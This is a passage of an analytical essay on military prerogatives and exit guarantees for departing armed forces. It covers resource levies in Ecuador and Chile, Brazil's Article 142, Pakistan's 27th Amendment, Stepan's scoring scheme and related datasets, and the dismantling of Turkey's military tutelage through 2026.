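Grimes and Pion-Berlin count ten countries that have imposed levies on natural resources for their armed forces, among them Peru, Indonesia, Nigeria and Myanmar. They compare only Chile and Ecuador, which they chose because both armies left power in a strong position and relied on export revenue. They warn against generalising from two cases.

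Ecuador's military handed over power in 1979, and ten years later a new oil law confirmed the armed forces' right to 8 percent of oil export revenue and nearly half of certain royalties. In December 1999 President Jamil Mahuad let the royalty share lapse. Colonels joined indigenous protesters in overthrowing him the next month, and their leader, Lucio Gutiérrez, gave the lost oil money as one reason. The military high command soon put the vice-president, Gustavo Noboa, in office. He paid the armed forces 150 million dollars in compensation, although the royalties had brought them only 80 million in 1998.

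Ecuador's 8 percent share lasted until 2008, when an assembly controlled by supporters of President Rafael Correa abolished it and voters approved a new constitution without it. Correa had already appointed the country's first civilian defence minister. Grimes and Pion-Berlin think the decisive factor was that the army had no large party to defend it. Ecuador's officers had relied on the threat of force and their own seat in the cabinet, while Chile's had allies with enough votes to block reform. The end of border disputes does not explain the timing, since Chile kept its levy for 35 years after making peace with Argentina in 1984, and Ecuador kept its share for ten years after settling with Peru.

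Their article, published in the month that Congress voted to abolish Chile's levy, described the levy as still in force. The repeal does not refute their explanation, since they had noticed that the right was losing patience, and a president from the right led it. But the explanation is hard to test, because the clearest sign that an army's allies are strong is that they win the votes on its privileges, which is the result to be explained. The Ecuadorian coup suggests that it also matters whether the army can still remove a government that cuts its income, a factor the study treats as less important by the 2000s.

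### Brazil's service ministries and Article 142

Brazil's generals secured no earmark like Chile's and no comparable minimum budget, so deputies could move money from defence to projects in their own districts. The political scientist Wendy Hunter, whose work Grimes and Pion-Berlin cite, argues that politicians who wanted money for their districts had good reason to stand up to the armed forces.

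Brazil's military kept its influence mainly through the cabinet. Until 1999 the army, navy and air force each had a ministry headed by the service's top officer, who commanded the service and took part in political decisions. No civilian minister stood between these officers and the president. But the president could dismiss them, so their legal position was much weaker than Pinochet's. Fernando Henrique Cardoso merged the ministries into a defence ministry in June 1999 and chose a civilian to lead it, but generals held the post from 2018 to 2022.

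The power to dismiss commanders did not always help democracy either. Civilian control protects an elected government from its army, but it gives little protection when the head of that government wants a coup. In March 2021 President Jair Bolsonaro sacked his defence minister, and all three service commanders left the next day. Of the successors who led the services in late 2022, the army and air force commanders testified that they had refused to join his attempt to stay in power, while the navy commander received a prison sentence for supporting it.

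Article 142 of Brazil's 1988 constitution gives the armed forces a less clearly defined political role. It places them under the president's supreme authority and makes them responsible for defending the country, guaranteeing the constitutional powers (the presidency, Congress and the courts) and, if any of the three asks, protecting law and order. The jurist Ives Gandra Martins concluded that if two powers clashed, one of them could call in the armed forces to settle the dispute. Bolsonaro's supporters used this reading to demand military intervention against the Supreme Court.

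Critics described the proposed role of Brazil's armed forces as arbiter between the branches of government as a "moderating power", a term from the constitution of 1824, which let the emperor dismiss ministers and dissolve the lower house. Justice Luiz Fux rejected the idea in a provisional ruling in June 2020, in a case brought by the Democratic Labour Party, and the full Supreme Court agreed unanimously in April 2024. The justices reasoned that the armed forces cannot arbitrate between branches to which they are subordinate, and that the president may not use his authority over them against Congress or the courts.

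Like the 1979 amnesty, Article 142 is worded loosely enough for the military's defenders to claim more than its drafters openly wrote. The court read the amnesty in the military's favour but Article 142 against it, perhaps partly because upholding the amnesty left old crimes unpunished, while a moderating power would have allowed soldiers to overrule the justices. The ruling on Article 142 settled its legal meaning but left the wording unchanged, so officers can still interpret it differently.

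### Pakistan's 27th Amendment

Pakistan's parliament gave its army chief immunity and secure command in November 2025, although he was not leaving power. Field Marshal Asim Munir did not formally govern the country, but the army has long had great influence over its civilian governments. The lower house passed the 27th Amendment by 234 votes to 4 while much of the opposition boycotted the vote, and the president signed it on 13 November. Its terms on the armed forces are unusually favourable to one man:

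- The army chief also becomes Chief of Defence Forces, above the navy and the air force. The amendment abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, which officers from any service could hold.
- The prime minister appoints the commander of the country's nuclear forces from the army, on the army chief's recommendation.
- An officer with the rank of field marshal keeps the rank, its privileges and his uniform for life. Parliament can strip him of them only by the procedure for impeaching a president, which takes two-thirds of all members of both houses.
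- He has the same immunity from criminal proceedings as the president, whose own immunity the amendment extended for life.

A separate change to the army law gave Munir a new five-year term from his appointment as Chief of Defence Forces in December 2025. The constitutional amendment that granted the immunity also moved constitutional cases from the Supreme Court to a new Federal Constitutional Court, and the government chose its first judges. In Chile, judges found ways around an amnesty that parliament could not repeal, but Pakistani judges who wanted to do the same would have to get past the new court.

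These military prerogatives are not yet an exit guarantee, because nobody gave up power in return for them. Munir can defend his own privileges while he commands the army, so the commitment problem will hardly arise until he retires and depends on a successor to protect them. The amendment may therefore become an exit guarantee later, as Chile's 1978 amnesty did.

Pakistan's history gives a departing ruler some reason to doubt legal protection. General Pervez Musharraf, who took power in 1999, had parliament validate his rule in the 17th Amendment of 2003. He resigned in 2008 under threat of impeachment, and parliament repealed the amendment in 2010. A special court sentenced him to death for treason in 2019, but he was in Dubai, where he died in 2023. The army protected him more than the constitution did, since he credited its chief with helping him leave the country in 2016.

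## How military prerogatives are measured

Armies hold such different privileges that it is hard to tell which has kept the most. Examples include Chile's copper levy, Ecuador's oil money and a Pakistani field marshal's right to remain in uniform for life. Political scientists therefore break military power into a fixed list of items and score each country on them.

### Stepan's eleven prerogatives

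The best-known list of military prerogatives is in *Rethinking Military Politics* (1988), by the American political scientist Alfred Stepan. Stepan separated the military as government, the officers who run the state, from the military as institution, the organisation that remains when they leave office. He counted as a prerogative any right the armed forces assume they have acquired, formally or informally, whether or not anyone challenges it. He scored eleven prerogatives as low, moderate or high. The table paraphrases his descriptions of "low" and "high", and "moderate" covers the cases in between.

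| Prerogative | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional role in politics | None | Forces answer for internal order and decide when to act |
| Relation to the head of government | President or prime minister commands in law and practice | Serving officers hold real control |
| Coordination of defence | Minister, usually civilian, with civilian staff | Each service plans for itself |
| Serving officers in cabinet | Normally none | Several |
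| Role of parliament | Examines budgets, force size and weapons | Approves or rejects what it receives, with little information |
| Civilian defence officials | Experts who help make policy | Officers fill almost all senior posts |
| Intelligence | Civilian control and outside review | Generals run the main agencies without review |
| Police | Civilian ministry or local officials | Military command |
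| Promotions | Government has real choice | Officers choose and the president signs |
| State enterprises | Officers rarely run them | Officers hold key posts by law or custom |
| Courts | Military courts try only breaches of discipline | Military courts reach civilians and shield soldiers |

Stepan's second dimension is contestation, meaning how strongly the armed forces oppose the elected government's policies. He looked mainly at disputes over past human rights violations, over the forces' mission, structure and control, and over the military budget. The two dimensions give four extreme positions:

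- High prerogatives and high contestation put elected leaders in a nearly untenable position.
- High prerogatives and low contestation are what Stepan called "unequal civilian accommodation".
- Low prerogatives and high contestation put military leaders in a nearly untenable position.
- Low prerogatives and low contestation amount to civilian control.

Unequal accommodation is easy to mistake for civilian control, because in both the generals don't complain publicly and the soldiers stay in barracks. The difference shows only when a government tries to do something the army dislikes, and a government that expects trouble may never try. Stepan classified Brazil in the late 1980s as a case of unequal accommodation. President José Sarney had six military men in his cabinet and few open quarrels with the army, partly because he seldom challenged it.

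### Professional matters and political ones

Stepan's list treats control over police and control over promotions as privileges of the same kind. Pion-Berlin (1992), in *Military Autonomy and Emerging Democracies in South America*, argued that they can have opposite effects on democracy. An army that keeps politicians out of its training and junior promotions is acting defensively, and elected governments can tolerate that. An army that claims a say in internal security is taking power from the government.

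Pion-Berlin scored five countries on twelve issues and arranged the issues from professional to political, with a grey zone between them. The armed forces had kept most control over professional matters such as doctrine, education and junior promotions, even in Argentina after its defeat. They had less in the grey zone, which included budgets, arms production and senior appointments. But there were exceptions at both ends. Governments cut troop numbers, although these are a professional matter, and Argentina's fell by 49 percent between 1983 and 1987. And in four of the five countries, officers had largely escaped trial for human rights abuses, which civilians regard as a matter for the courts. Pion-Berlin argues that officers saw it differently because one indictment could implicate others along the chain of command.

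He gave each country only a relative average. If low counts as 0, moderate as 1 and high as 2, his scores come to 92 percent of the maximum for Brazil, 85 for Chile, 63 for Uruguay, 60 for Peru and 38 for Argentina. Chile's figure rests on ten issues, because the country had only just returned to elected government. Hunter's *State and Soldier in Latin America* puts Chile above Brazil, describing Chile's military as politically strong and Brazil's autonomy as intermediate. Hunter wrote a few years later, when Brazilian politicians had had more time to reduce the army's influence, so the two rankings may both have been right.

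Two of Pion-Berlin's rules measure results rather than power. He scored autonomy over budgets and force levels by whether spending and troop numbers had risen or fallen. Argentina's defence spending fell by 40 percent between 1983 and 1986, but the country was also in a debt crisis, which can force cuts on even a very influential army.

Croissant, Kuehn and colleagues, in *Beyond the fallacy of coup-ism*, changed the question from what privileges the army holds to who makes the decisions. They divided decisions into five areas:

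- elite recruitment, or who can hold political office and how
- public policy outside security and defence
- internal security
- national defence
- military organisation, including doctrine, procurement and promotions

Under this scheme, an elected government can hand a task to the army without losing control if it chose freely and can take the task back. Soldiers who guard polling stations at a minister's request count against civilian control only if the minister could not have refused. This definition is better than a list of privileges but harder to apply, because coders have to know what would have happened if the minister had said no.

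### The datasets

For decades, researchers comparing many countries mostly counted coups, which are easy to observe. David Kuehn and Aurel Croissant have since scored the five areas for 66 democracies between 1974 and 2010. Grewal's (2024) review of their book, *Routes to Reform*, reports that new democracies had done well at removing soldiers from political office and general policy, but much less well in the other three areas. Pion-Berlin found a similar pattern in a far smaller sample.

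Croissant, Eschenauer and Kamerling (2018), in *Political Roles of the Military 2.0*, cover dictatorships as well. Their dataset describes 120 countries on 1 January of each year from 1999 to 2016, using six indicators:

- Origin is 1 if the regime began with a military takeover or civil war and any elections since were neither free nor fair. It returns to 0 after 25 years.
- Leader is 1 for a serving officer or rebel leader, 0.8 for a retired officer and 0 for anyone else.
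- Defence minister is 1 for a serving officer.
- Veto power is 1 if the Bertelsmann Transformation Index, a German foundation's country ratings, identifies the military as a veto player.
- Repression is 1 if soldiers act against opposition at home, including armed rebels.
- Impunity is 1 if soldiers commit crimes and the courts do not punish them, or punish them far too lightly.

Some of these rules produce odd results. A junta that took power in 1988 is no longer coded as having a military origin after 2013, unless coders decide that a new regime has begun since. An army that fights rebels on an elected government's orders gets the same repression score as one that crushes protests on its own initiative. Because every indicator except the leader's background is scored either 0 or 1, an army can lose much of its influence without any change in its score.

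The codebook gives no figure for agreement between coders, which matters most for judgements such as veto power and impunity. Raw agreement can also mislead. If two coders each give a score of 1 to a tenth of countries at random, they will agree 82 percent of the time, so researchers usually report a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. The Varieties of Democracy project in Gothenburg, Sweden, instead asks several experts about each country, adjusts for how strict each one is and publishes an uncertainty range. But its military index mainly records whether the armed forces can appoint or remove the head of government, a small part of Stepan's list. *Multidimensional Measures of Militarization (M3)* is broader, with 30 indicators and 140,000 observations from 1990 to 2020. It covers material and societal militarisation as well as political power, so a country can score high because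 it has many soldiers.

### Chile and Myanmar on the same scale

Stepan published his list before Chile's handover and long before Myanmar's opening. The scores below rate his items for Chile just after the handover of March 1990, Chile after the last reforms took effect in March 2006, and Myanmar after Thein Sein became president in 2011. High counts as 2, moderate as 1 and low as 0. The scores are illustrative, and a different scorer would change some of them.

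| Prerogative | Chile 1990 | Chile 2006 | Myanmar 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional role | 2: guarantors of the institutional order | 0: all state bodies share that duty | 2: a part in national political leadership |
| Head of government | 2: president cannot dismiss Pinochet | 0: president can remove commanders | 2: commander-in-chief heads the forces |
| Coordination of defence | 1: civilian minister, weak hold on the services | 1: much the same until 2010 | 2: army's nominee is minister |
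| Officers in cabinet | 0: none | 0: none | 2: three ministries |
| Parliament | 2: budget floor and secret copper money | 2: copper money at its peak share | 2: special fund beyond parliament's control |
| Civilian officials | 2: few with expertise | 1: a small group | 2: officers dominate |
| Intelligence | 2: each service runs its own | 1: civilian agency, but services keep their units | 2: military agency dominates |
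| Police | 1: separate force under defence ministry | 1: the same until 2011 | 2: under the army's home affairs minister |
| Promotions | 2: president can reject but not propose | 1: same rule, but commanders are removable | 2: commander decides |
| State enterprises | 1: services own arms firms | 1: the same | 2: army conglomerates |
| Courts | 2: military courts try many civilians | 1: fewer cases, and civilian judges try old crimes | 2: commander has the final word |
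| Total out of 22 | 17 | 9 | 22 |

These totals give every item equal weight, which is a choice. The next table shows each total as a percentage of the maximum under four rules.

| Rule | Chile 1990 | Chile 2006 | Myanmar 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 77 | 41 | 100 |
| Triple weight for constitutional role, head of government and cabinet | 74 | 26 | 100 |
| Triple weight for parliament and state enterprises | 77 | 50 | 100 |
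| Equal weights, but high counts as 3 | 73 | 30 | 100 |

Changing the weights never changes the order, but it does change the size of Chile's progress. Chile's score falls by 47 points if political power is weighted most heavily and by 27 if money is. Single judgements also affect the score. Pion-Berlin scored Chile's defence organisation as low, because it had one ministry under a civilian, and its senior promotions as moderate, because the president could reject a candidate. Using those two scores would lower Chile's 1990 score from 77 percent to 68.

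Even when all items have equal weight, some powers count more than others because they affect several items. In Myanmar, the commander's right to nominate three ministers accounts for the high scores on cabinet posts, police and coordination of defence. Myanmar's total of 22 is the scale's maximum. The junta of 2010 would have scored the same, so the figures do not reflect the change that year to a partly elected parliament.

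Contestation was high in Chile in 1990, as the army showed by putting its troops on alert that December, but low in 2006. It was also low in Myanmar in 2011, because the president was a former general who had little to dispute with the commander. Stepan's scheme puts Chile close to civilian control by 2006 and Myanmar deep in unequal accommodation, which describes the two countries better than their calm alone would.

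### What the scores miss

None of Stepan's eleven items covers seats in parliament, so Chile's appointed senators and the seats reserved for Myanmar's army do not directly raise the totals above. A scorer could count them under the item on the military's constitutional role, but Myanmar already has the maximum score on that item.

Unused powers are harder to score. Myanmar's emergency clause went unused from 2011 to 2021, and an observer in 2019 could reasonably have thought it had no practical force. Grewal sees the same difficulty in measuring civilian control more generally. When soldiers obey, they may be submitting to civilians, they may happen to agree, or the civilians may already have given them what they wanted.

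Informal influence leaves even less evidence. BTI Blog's *Military Influence* mentions allegations that senior Brazilian officers backed the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff in 2016. If they did, they used no formal prerogative, so a coder working from laws and appointments would have missed it.

Stepan's item on state enterprises records who holds the posts, so it misses firms owned privately by soldiers or by their pension funds. Neither this item nor an inventory of the army's factories would show an army's power over other people's businesses. In Egypt after the 2013 coup, for example, the military-backed regime kept former president Hosni Mubarak's business allies on the margins and denied independent tycoons a role in economic policy, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Military and Private Business Actors in the Global South* (2024).

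Civilians give the military some of its prerogatives, but a list of privileges scores these the same as powers the army has seized. Beliakova, in *Erosion of Civilian Control in Democracies*, distinguishes three ways in which control erodes: competition, insubordination and deference, in which civilians leave decisions to officers. In Peru in the 1980s, elected governments gave the army wide powers over provinces where it was fighting the Shining Path, and Pion-Berlin notes that many officers took on the task very reluctantly.

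However, even a government that willingly grants the military prerogatives may be responding to danger. Egypt's elected president, Mohamed Morsi, let the army keep its autonomy and extend some of its prerogatives, and the constitution of December 2012 required the defence minister to be an officer. In January 2013, Carnegie Endowment (2013) described these concessions as made in exchange for the army's compliance while the Muslim Brotherhood consolidated its rule. The army overthrew Morsi that July.

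### Prerogatives, coups and democratic survival

Kuehn and Croissant (2023), in *Democratic survival and quality*, found statistically significant associations between stronger civilian control and both longer survival of democracy and better protection of civil and political rights. The 66 democracies they studied had 18 breakdowns between 1974 and 2010, which they sort by whether the military was perpetrator, partner or bystander. A count of coups would omit cases in which an elected leader destroyed democracy with the army's help.

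Grewal reports that armies acting as partners tended to be under stronger civilian control than armies that stood by. One explanation is that an obedient army will also obey an order to close parliament. Partners were also more likely to have a role in internal security.

President Alberto Fujimori of Peru shut down Congress in April 1992 with the army's support. Six months later, Pion-Berlin published scores for military autonomy in five countries, and Peru's was in the middle. Brazil and Chile scored much higher and remained democracies. Five countries are too few to prove much, but they show that a country's total score can be a poor guide to whether its democracy will fail.

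Prerogatives are correlated with democratic breakdown, but it is much less certain that they cause it. Grewal points out that a country in constant crisis may fail both to control its army and to keep its democracy. Strong armies are also the ones that obtain prerogatives, and they would be more able to stage a coup even without them. Both problems would make prerogatives look more harmful than they are.

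The choice of cases creates a bias in the other direction. Kuehn and Croissant left out democracies that lasted only a year or two, and coups tend to come early. In an invented example, 50 new democracies have high prerogatives and 50 have low ones. In the first two years, 15 of the first group and 5 of the second collapse. Later, a fifth of the survivors in each group collapse, 7 in the first and 9 in the second. Altogether, 44 percent of the first group and 28 percent of the second have failed, but a study that starts in the third year would show a failure rate of 20 percent in both, and prerogatives would appear to make no difference. This may help explain why only economic development and a strong civil society were statistically significant among the eleven factors that Kuehn and Croissant expected to influence civilian control, which included a history of military rule and military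 control of the transition.

The most useful comparison for judging an exit guarantee would be between governments that confronted their armies and governments that appeased similar ones. Kuehn and Croissant classify punishment, monitoring and playing rival units off against each other as robust strategies, and appeasement and the promotion of friendly officers as weak ones. They examined these strategies in six case studies, including Chile, Spain and South Korea, but did not measure them in their statistical analysis. Comparison is also difficult because governments choose a strategy according to how dangerous their army looks. Chile's politicians waited until the army was weak before they took away its prerogatives, so the calm that followed is not evidence of what would have happened if they had tried in 1990.

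## Turkey: military tutelage dismantled without lasting democracy

Turkey's politicians confronted the army while it was still strong, and between 2001 and 2018 they took away almost every power the generals had kept when they last handed over government, in 1983. The army now obeys the president. But the opposition's most popular politician, İstanbul's mayor Ekrem İmamoğlu, has been in jail since March 2025, and in 2026 a court removed the leader of his party.

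Turkey's generals lost military tutelage, the supervision of elected governments by armed forces that claim the right to correct or remove them. A military prerogative can be much narrower. Chile's copper levy, for example, did not stop a government from running the schools as it liked, whereas Turkey's generals claimed a say over schools too.

Cizre (2004) explains in *Problems of democratic governance of civil-military relations in Turkey* that the army largely decided what counted as a threat to national security, and that in the 1990s it ranked Islamic activism and Kurdish nationalism above foreign enemies. This turned ordinary political disputes into security matters, on which commanders expected ministers to give way. The army also had wide public support, which it cultivated through conscription and the school system, so it seldom needed force.

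### The generals' instruments after 1980

The claim was older than the coup of 1980. A law of 1935 made the army responsible for defending the republic as well as the country, and the officers who seized power in 1960 and 1980 cited this duty, which a 1961 law had repeated, as their legal basis. General Kenan Evren led the second of these coups, on 12 September 1980. His junta governed for three years and then left on its own terms. The constitutional scholar Ergun Özbudun called the handover "almost a textbook example" of a departing regime dictating its conditions, as quoted by Eldem (2017), in *Democratic Control and Military Effectiveness of the Turkish Armed Forces*. The main instruments were:

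- The 1982 constitution. Voters approved it by 91 percent in a referendum that also made Evren president until 1989. It shut the leading politicians of the old parties out of politics for up to ten years.
- Provisional Article 15. Nobody could bring criminal, financial or legal claims against the junta, its governments or the assembly it had appointed.
- The National Security Council, where commanders sat with ministers. The cabinet had to give priority to its recommendations, and a general ran a permanent secretariat that could demand information from any ministry.
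- Separate courts. Military judges tried soldiers, and civilians for some offences. No court could review the promotions and dismissals that the generals decided in the Supreme Military Council.

Provisional Article 15 was a self-amnesty written into Turkey's constitution, like the immunity clause in Myanmar's. Turkey's army, unlike Myanmar's, held no seats in parliament. From 1987, three-fifths of the deputies and a majority of voters could remove the clause, but they did not do so until 2010.

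How much the army could dictate depended on who governed. Turgut Özal, prime minister from 1983, passed over the army's preferred candidate for chief of the general staff in 1987. As president during the Gulf crisis of 1990, he took such complete charge of policy that the chief he had chosen resigned. After Özal died in 1993, weak coalitions governed and the army regained its influence under the same constitution.

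In 1997 the army brought down a government without taking power. The prime minister, Necmettin Erbakan, led the Islamist Welfare Party, which had come first in the 1995 election with 21 percent of the vote. On 28 February the commanders on the National Security Council presented him with 18 measures against "reactionary" Islam. One was eight years of compulsory secular schooling, which closed the middle grades of religious schools. The army then campaigned against him together with business associations, trade unions, most of the press and senior judges, until he resigned in June. The Constitutional Court dissolved his party the next year. Another court sent the party's popular mayor of İstanbul, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, to prison for inciting religious hatred.

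### Reforms for Europe

The European Union accepted Turkey as a candidate for membership in December 1999 and expected it to put the army under civilian control. A coalition government made the first important change in October 2001, when constitutional amendments gave civilians a majority on the National Security Council and reduced its decisions to advice. Erdoğan's new Justice and Development Party (AKP) won the November 2002 election and went further. In August 2003 parliament took away the power of the council's secretariat to monitor ministries and opened the secretariat's leadership to civilians. The chief of the general staff lost the right to call council meetings. In 2004 a diplomat became the council's first civilian secretary-general, and another constitutional amendment let auditors inspect military property.

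Eldem thinks the generals accepted all this because most of them wanted Turkey to join the EU. They saw membership as completing the westernising revolution of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the general who founded the republic, and had said so in public. The AKP could therefore present each loss of military power as a step towards a goal the army shared. The chief of the general staff, Hilmi Özkök, managed the change skilfully, according to *Turkey's top general encourages acceptance of reforms*.

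The Washington Institute, an American think tank, correctly judged that the 2003 package eliminated the structures through which the army had influenced politics. But Cizre had doubted that structures were the main problem, because the EU's model came from Eastern Europe, where armies had long obeyed a ruling party and had no tradition of guarding the state against politicians.

### The confrontation of 2007 and the trials

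On the night of 27 April 2007 the general staff posted a statement on its website warning that the army would defend secularism. Its target was the AKP's candidate for president, Abdullah Gül, whose wife wore a headscarf. Days later the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of voting in parliament because too few deputies had attended. Erbakan had given way under this kind of pressure, but the AKP called an early election and raised its share of the vote from 34 percent to 47. Parliament elected Gül in August and the army did nothing. The generals had been able to correct governments as long as politicians believed that voters, or at least influential people, would side with the military.

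The courts remained a danger to the AKP. In July 2008 six of the eleven constitutional judges voted to close the party, one short of the seven needed. By then the government had grown close to the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in Pennsylvania. Gülen had many sympathisers among police officers, prosecutors and judges, and these officials ran two huge trials. One concerned "Ergenekon", supposedly a secret nationalist organisation planning to overthrow the government, and the other "Sledgehammer", supposedly a plan for a coup in 2003.

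The Sledgehammer case rested on computer files that an informant gave to the newspaper *Taraf* in January 2010. They described a plan to bomb a mosque and shoot down a Turkish jet as a pretext for a takeover. The documents were unsigned, and the main CDs were dated March 2003. Arsenal (2012), an American forensic firm working for the defence, found that 67 of the Office documents on two of the CDs contained references to Calibri. Microsoft did not release that typeface until 2006 at the earliest, so someone had worked on the files at least three years after their supposed date, on a computer with its clock set back.

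*The Plot Against the Generals* (Rodrik, 2014) lists other anachronisms, such as a drug company that appears under a name it took only after an Italian firm bought it in 2008. Dani Rodrik, an economist, is the son-in-law of the lead defendant, General Çetin Doğan, and blames Gülen's followers for the forgery, but the evidence about the typeface does not depend on his account. An article from Boston University points out that Arsenal was not asked whether anyone had planned a coup. Rodrik concedes that officers at a real army seminar in March 2003 named AKP politicians while discussing an imaginary Islamist uprising, but 313 of the 365 defendants did not attend it.

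The trial court declared all the digital evidence authentic, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Evidence in Balyoz case not fabricated, court announces*. The judges reasoned that opening an old file in newer software could make it look newer. That explanation fails because a CD burned in 2003 cannot contain traces of software from 2007. If someone had reopened and saved the files in newer software, the CD was made later than its date.

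In September 2012 the Sledgehammer court convicted 331 serving and retired officers. A separate court convicted 254 people in the Ergenekon case in August 2013, including a former chief of the general staff. The alliance between Erdoğan and Gülen broke down that December, when prosecutors opened corruption investigations into people close to four ministers. Government politicians then began saying that there had been a plot against the army. The Constitutional Court ruled in June 2014 that the Sledgehammer trial had been unfair, and a retrial acquitted 236 defendants in March 2015. JURIST's *Turkish court acquits 62 officers jailed for 2003 coup plot* (2015) reported the remaining acquittals a week later. The retrial court called the digital evidence "definitely fabricated", according to Daily Sabah's *Evidence Gülenist figure Baransu presented in coup plot case ‘definitely fabricated’* (2015).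 Daily Sabah supports the government, which by then had its own reasons to blame Gülen. In 2016 an appeal court overturned the Ergenekon convictions too.

The acquittals did not restore the old command. The chief of the general staff and the three service commanders had resigned together in July 2011 over the detained officers' lost promotions, and Erdoğan chose their successors. Sixty-nine detained generals and admirals had to retire between 2012 and 2014. The Supreme Military Council promoted three of the 46 colonels whose promotions the case had held up.

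### The end of Evren's immunity

On 12 September 2010, thirty years to the day after the coup, 58 percent of voters approved a package of constitutional amendments that abolished Provisional Article 15, which had given the junta immunity. The package also confined military courts to military offences and let civilian courts try officers for crimes against the state, which cleared the way for the Sledgehammer trial. Other amendments enlarged the Constitutional Court and the council that appoints and promotes judges. Many liberals voted for the package because it ended the junta's immunity, but there was a single vote on all the amendments, so they could not support that change and reject the enlargement of the two judicial bodies.

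Evren and the former air force commander Tahsin Şahinkaya, the last survivors of the five-man junta, went on trial in Ankara in April 2012. Their lawyers argued that a court could not try the men who had founded its own constitutional order. In June 2014 the court sentenced both to life imprisonment and reduced them to the rank of private. Evren, aged 96, was in a military hospital. He died in May 2015 and Şahinkaya two months later, before their appeals had ended, so neither conviction became final. Provisional Article 15 had protected them for 28 years, longer than any South American amnesty that eventually failed, except perhaps Chile's.

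### The coup attempt of 2016 and the new presidency

On 15 July 2016 part of the army tried to seize power, against the orders of the high command. Soldiers bombed parliament and fired on crowds, and about 250 people died resisting them. The government blamed Gülen, who denied involvement until his death in 2024. Some of the officers involved had reportedly risen into posts that the Sledgehammer trials had emptied, so those prosecutions for an imaginary coup plot may have made the 2016 attempt easier.

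Erdoğan, president since 2014, governed under a state of emergency for the next two years. His government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree, including nearly half of the generals and admirals and roughly a quarter of judges and prosecutors. Decrees also closed the military academies and put the army, navy and air force under the defence ministry. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, 51 percent of voters approved an executive presidency, which abolished the post of prime minister and took effect after the elections of June 2018. The table compares the main institutions before and after these changes.

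| Institution | After the handover of 1983 | Since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | Five commanders and five civilians, with priority for its advice | Civilian majority, advice only |
| Supreme Military Council | Prime minister, defence minister and 15 generals and admirals | President, vice-president, six ministers and four commanders |
| Chief of the general staff | Answers to the prime minister | President appoints him, and he answers to the defence minister |
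| Military courts | Try soldiers and some civilians | None in peacetime |
| Council that appoints judges | Minister, his deputy and five judges whom the president picks from the high courts' nominees | Minister, his deputy, four presidential appointees and seven members elected by parliament |

Turkey's military would now score far lower on Stepan's list of prerogatives than it did in 1983. But the president appoints the vice-president, ministers and commanders who sit with him on the Supreme Military Council, so he is its only elected member.

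### Who gained the power the army lost

The case for removing military prerogatives usually runs as follows:

- An army with tutelary powers can override the government that voters chose.
- Removing those powers hands them to the elected government.
- Voters, courts, parliament and the press can hold that government to account, as they never could the generals.
- The country therefore becomes more democratic.

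The Turkish case supports the claims about the army. The generals did override elected governments, and the government did take over their powers, but accountability failed.

The courts posed a special difficulty because senior judges had been the army's allies. Courts had dissolved Erbakan's party and nearly dissolved Erdoğan's, so a government that wanted to end tutelage had good reason to change the judges, but those judges were also supposed to restrain the government. Parliament gained little from the army's retreat. Eldem reports that the defence ministry's budget request ran to two and a half pages, that the defence committee had a staff of four, and that parliament took more than six years to pass the law on auditing military property.

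Voters remained a check, and in 2024 the opposition won local elections across the country. İmamoğlu of the Republican People's Party (CHP), first elected mayor of İstanbul in 2019, was re-elected. The courts have since undone much of that result. On 18 March 2025 İstanbul University annulled his degree, which the constitution requires a president to have. Police detained him the next day, shortly before the CHP chose him as its presidential candidate. Prosecutors accuse him of leading a criminal organisation and are seeking a sentence of up to 2,352 years. His trial, with 436 defendants, opened in March 2026, and he also faces a charge of political espionage. He denies the charges and calls them political.

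In November 2026 the Constitutional Court found by 14 votes to one that İmamoğlu's detention did not violate his rights, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, made the annulment of his degree final, according to bianet's *High courts uphold İmamoğlu’s diploma annulment, find no rights violation in detention*. The European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on his detention.

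On 18 November an Ankara court also sentenced him to two years and one month in prison and banned him from politics, for interfering in the vote at the CHP's 2023 congress. Neither penalty applies until higher courts confirm it. If the ban stands, the city council could choose a mayor from Erdoğan's coalition, according to The National's *Istanbul mayor faces ban from politics in boost for Erdogan* (2026). The case may have some basis. Delegates from his own party had complained of bribes, and prosecutors say that municipalities hired relatives of 24 delegates, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkish court once again sentences Imamoğlu to prison over voting fraud*. But a court had already used the same allegations to remove the party's leader, Özgür Özel, and reinstate the man he had defeated. One of the three acquitted defendants, the mayor of İzmir, had joined Erdoğan's party in October, according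 to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying Bloomberg. Turkey's judiciary denies that it acts under political pressure.

Özel left with 90 other deputies and founded the New Party, now the largest opposition group in parliament. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Główny rywal Erdogana wyeliminowany*, 63 of the party's deputies could lose their immunity from prosecution, and 36 CHP mayors have been arrested. The day before İmamoğlu's sentence, the authorities put a trustee in charge of Sözcü TV, the last major pro-opposition channel.

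These cases presumably also make it harder for Erdoğan to leave office. He was jailed under the generals' tutelage, and he has shown his opponents how much a government can do with friendly courts. If they won, he would have little reason to trust their promise not to do the same to him.

### Sound reforms or a flawed method

One interpretation is that the reforms were sound and later governments abused the result. The changes of 2001 to 2004 support this, since Parliament passed them openly, they followed ordinary European practice, and nobody went to jail because of them. On this view, the abuse began when the EU lost its influence. The EU froze part of the membership talks in 2006, and a government that no longer expected to join had less reason to respect EU standards.

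The competing reading holds that the method was flawed from the start. Rodrik argues that liberal intellectuals came to treat weakening the army as an end in itself, so they excused forged evidence and unfair trials as long as the defendants were officers. *Civil Military Relations during the AK Party Era* (2013) warned that the uneasy relations the trials left behind were hindering a democratic settlement. Eldem credits the EU reforms with a real change but also concludes that the government came to control the army more through coup cases than through institutions. The police and prosecutors who ran those cases answered to an unelected network, and the government learned that such cases worked.

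The flawed-method reading explains the years after 2007 better, but it is too harsh on the earlier reforms. Voters had defeated the army's 2007 threat against the government before the mass trials began, although defenders of the trials can say that the law alone had not prevented the threat. Twenty years earlier, Özal had overruled the army on its top appointment without arresting anyone. Chile's politicians needed fifteen years to win the power to dismiss commanders, which they did by changing the constitution with the votes of the army's former allies. Rival coalitions there have since inherited that power in turn, whereas one party has held it throughout in Turkey.

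The army may also have had less to do with the outcome than either reading implies. Hungary's government weakened the courts and press after 2010, though the country had no military tutelage to dismantle. A party that keeps winning elections and controls court appointments can do this in many countries. In Turkey, the end of tutelage removed one obstacle, and the trials and purges removed others.

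## What makes a promise to departing rulers last

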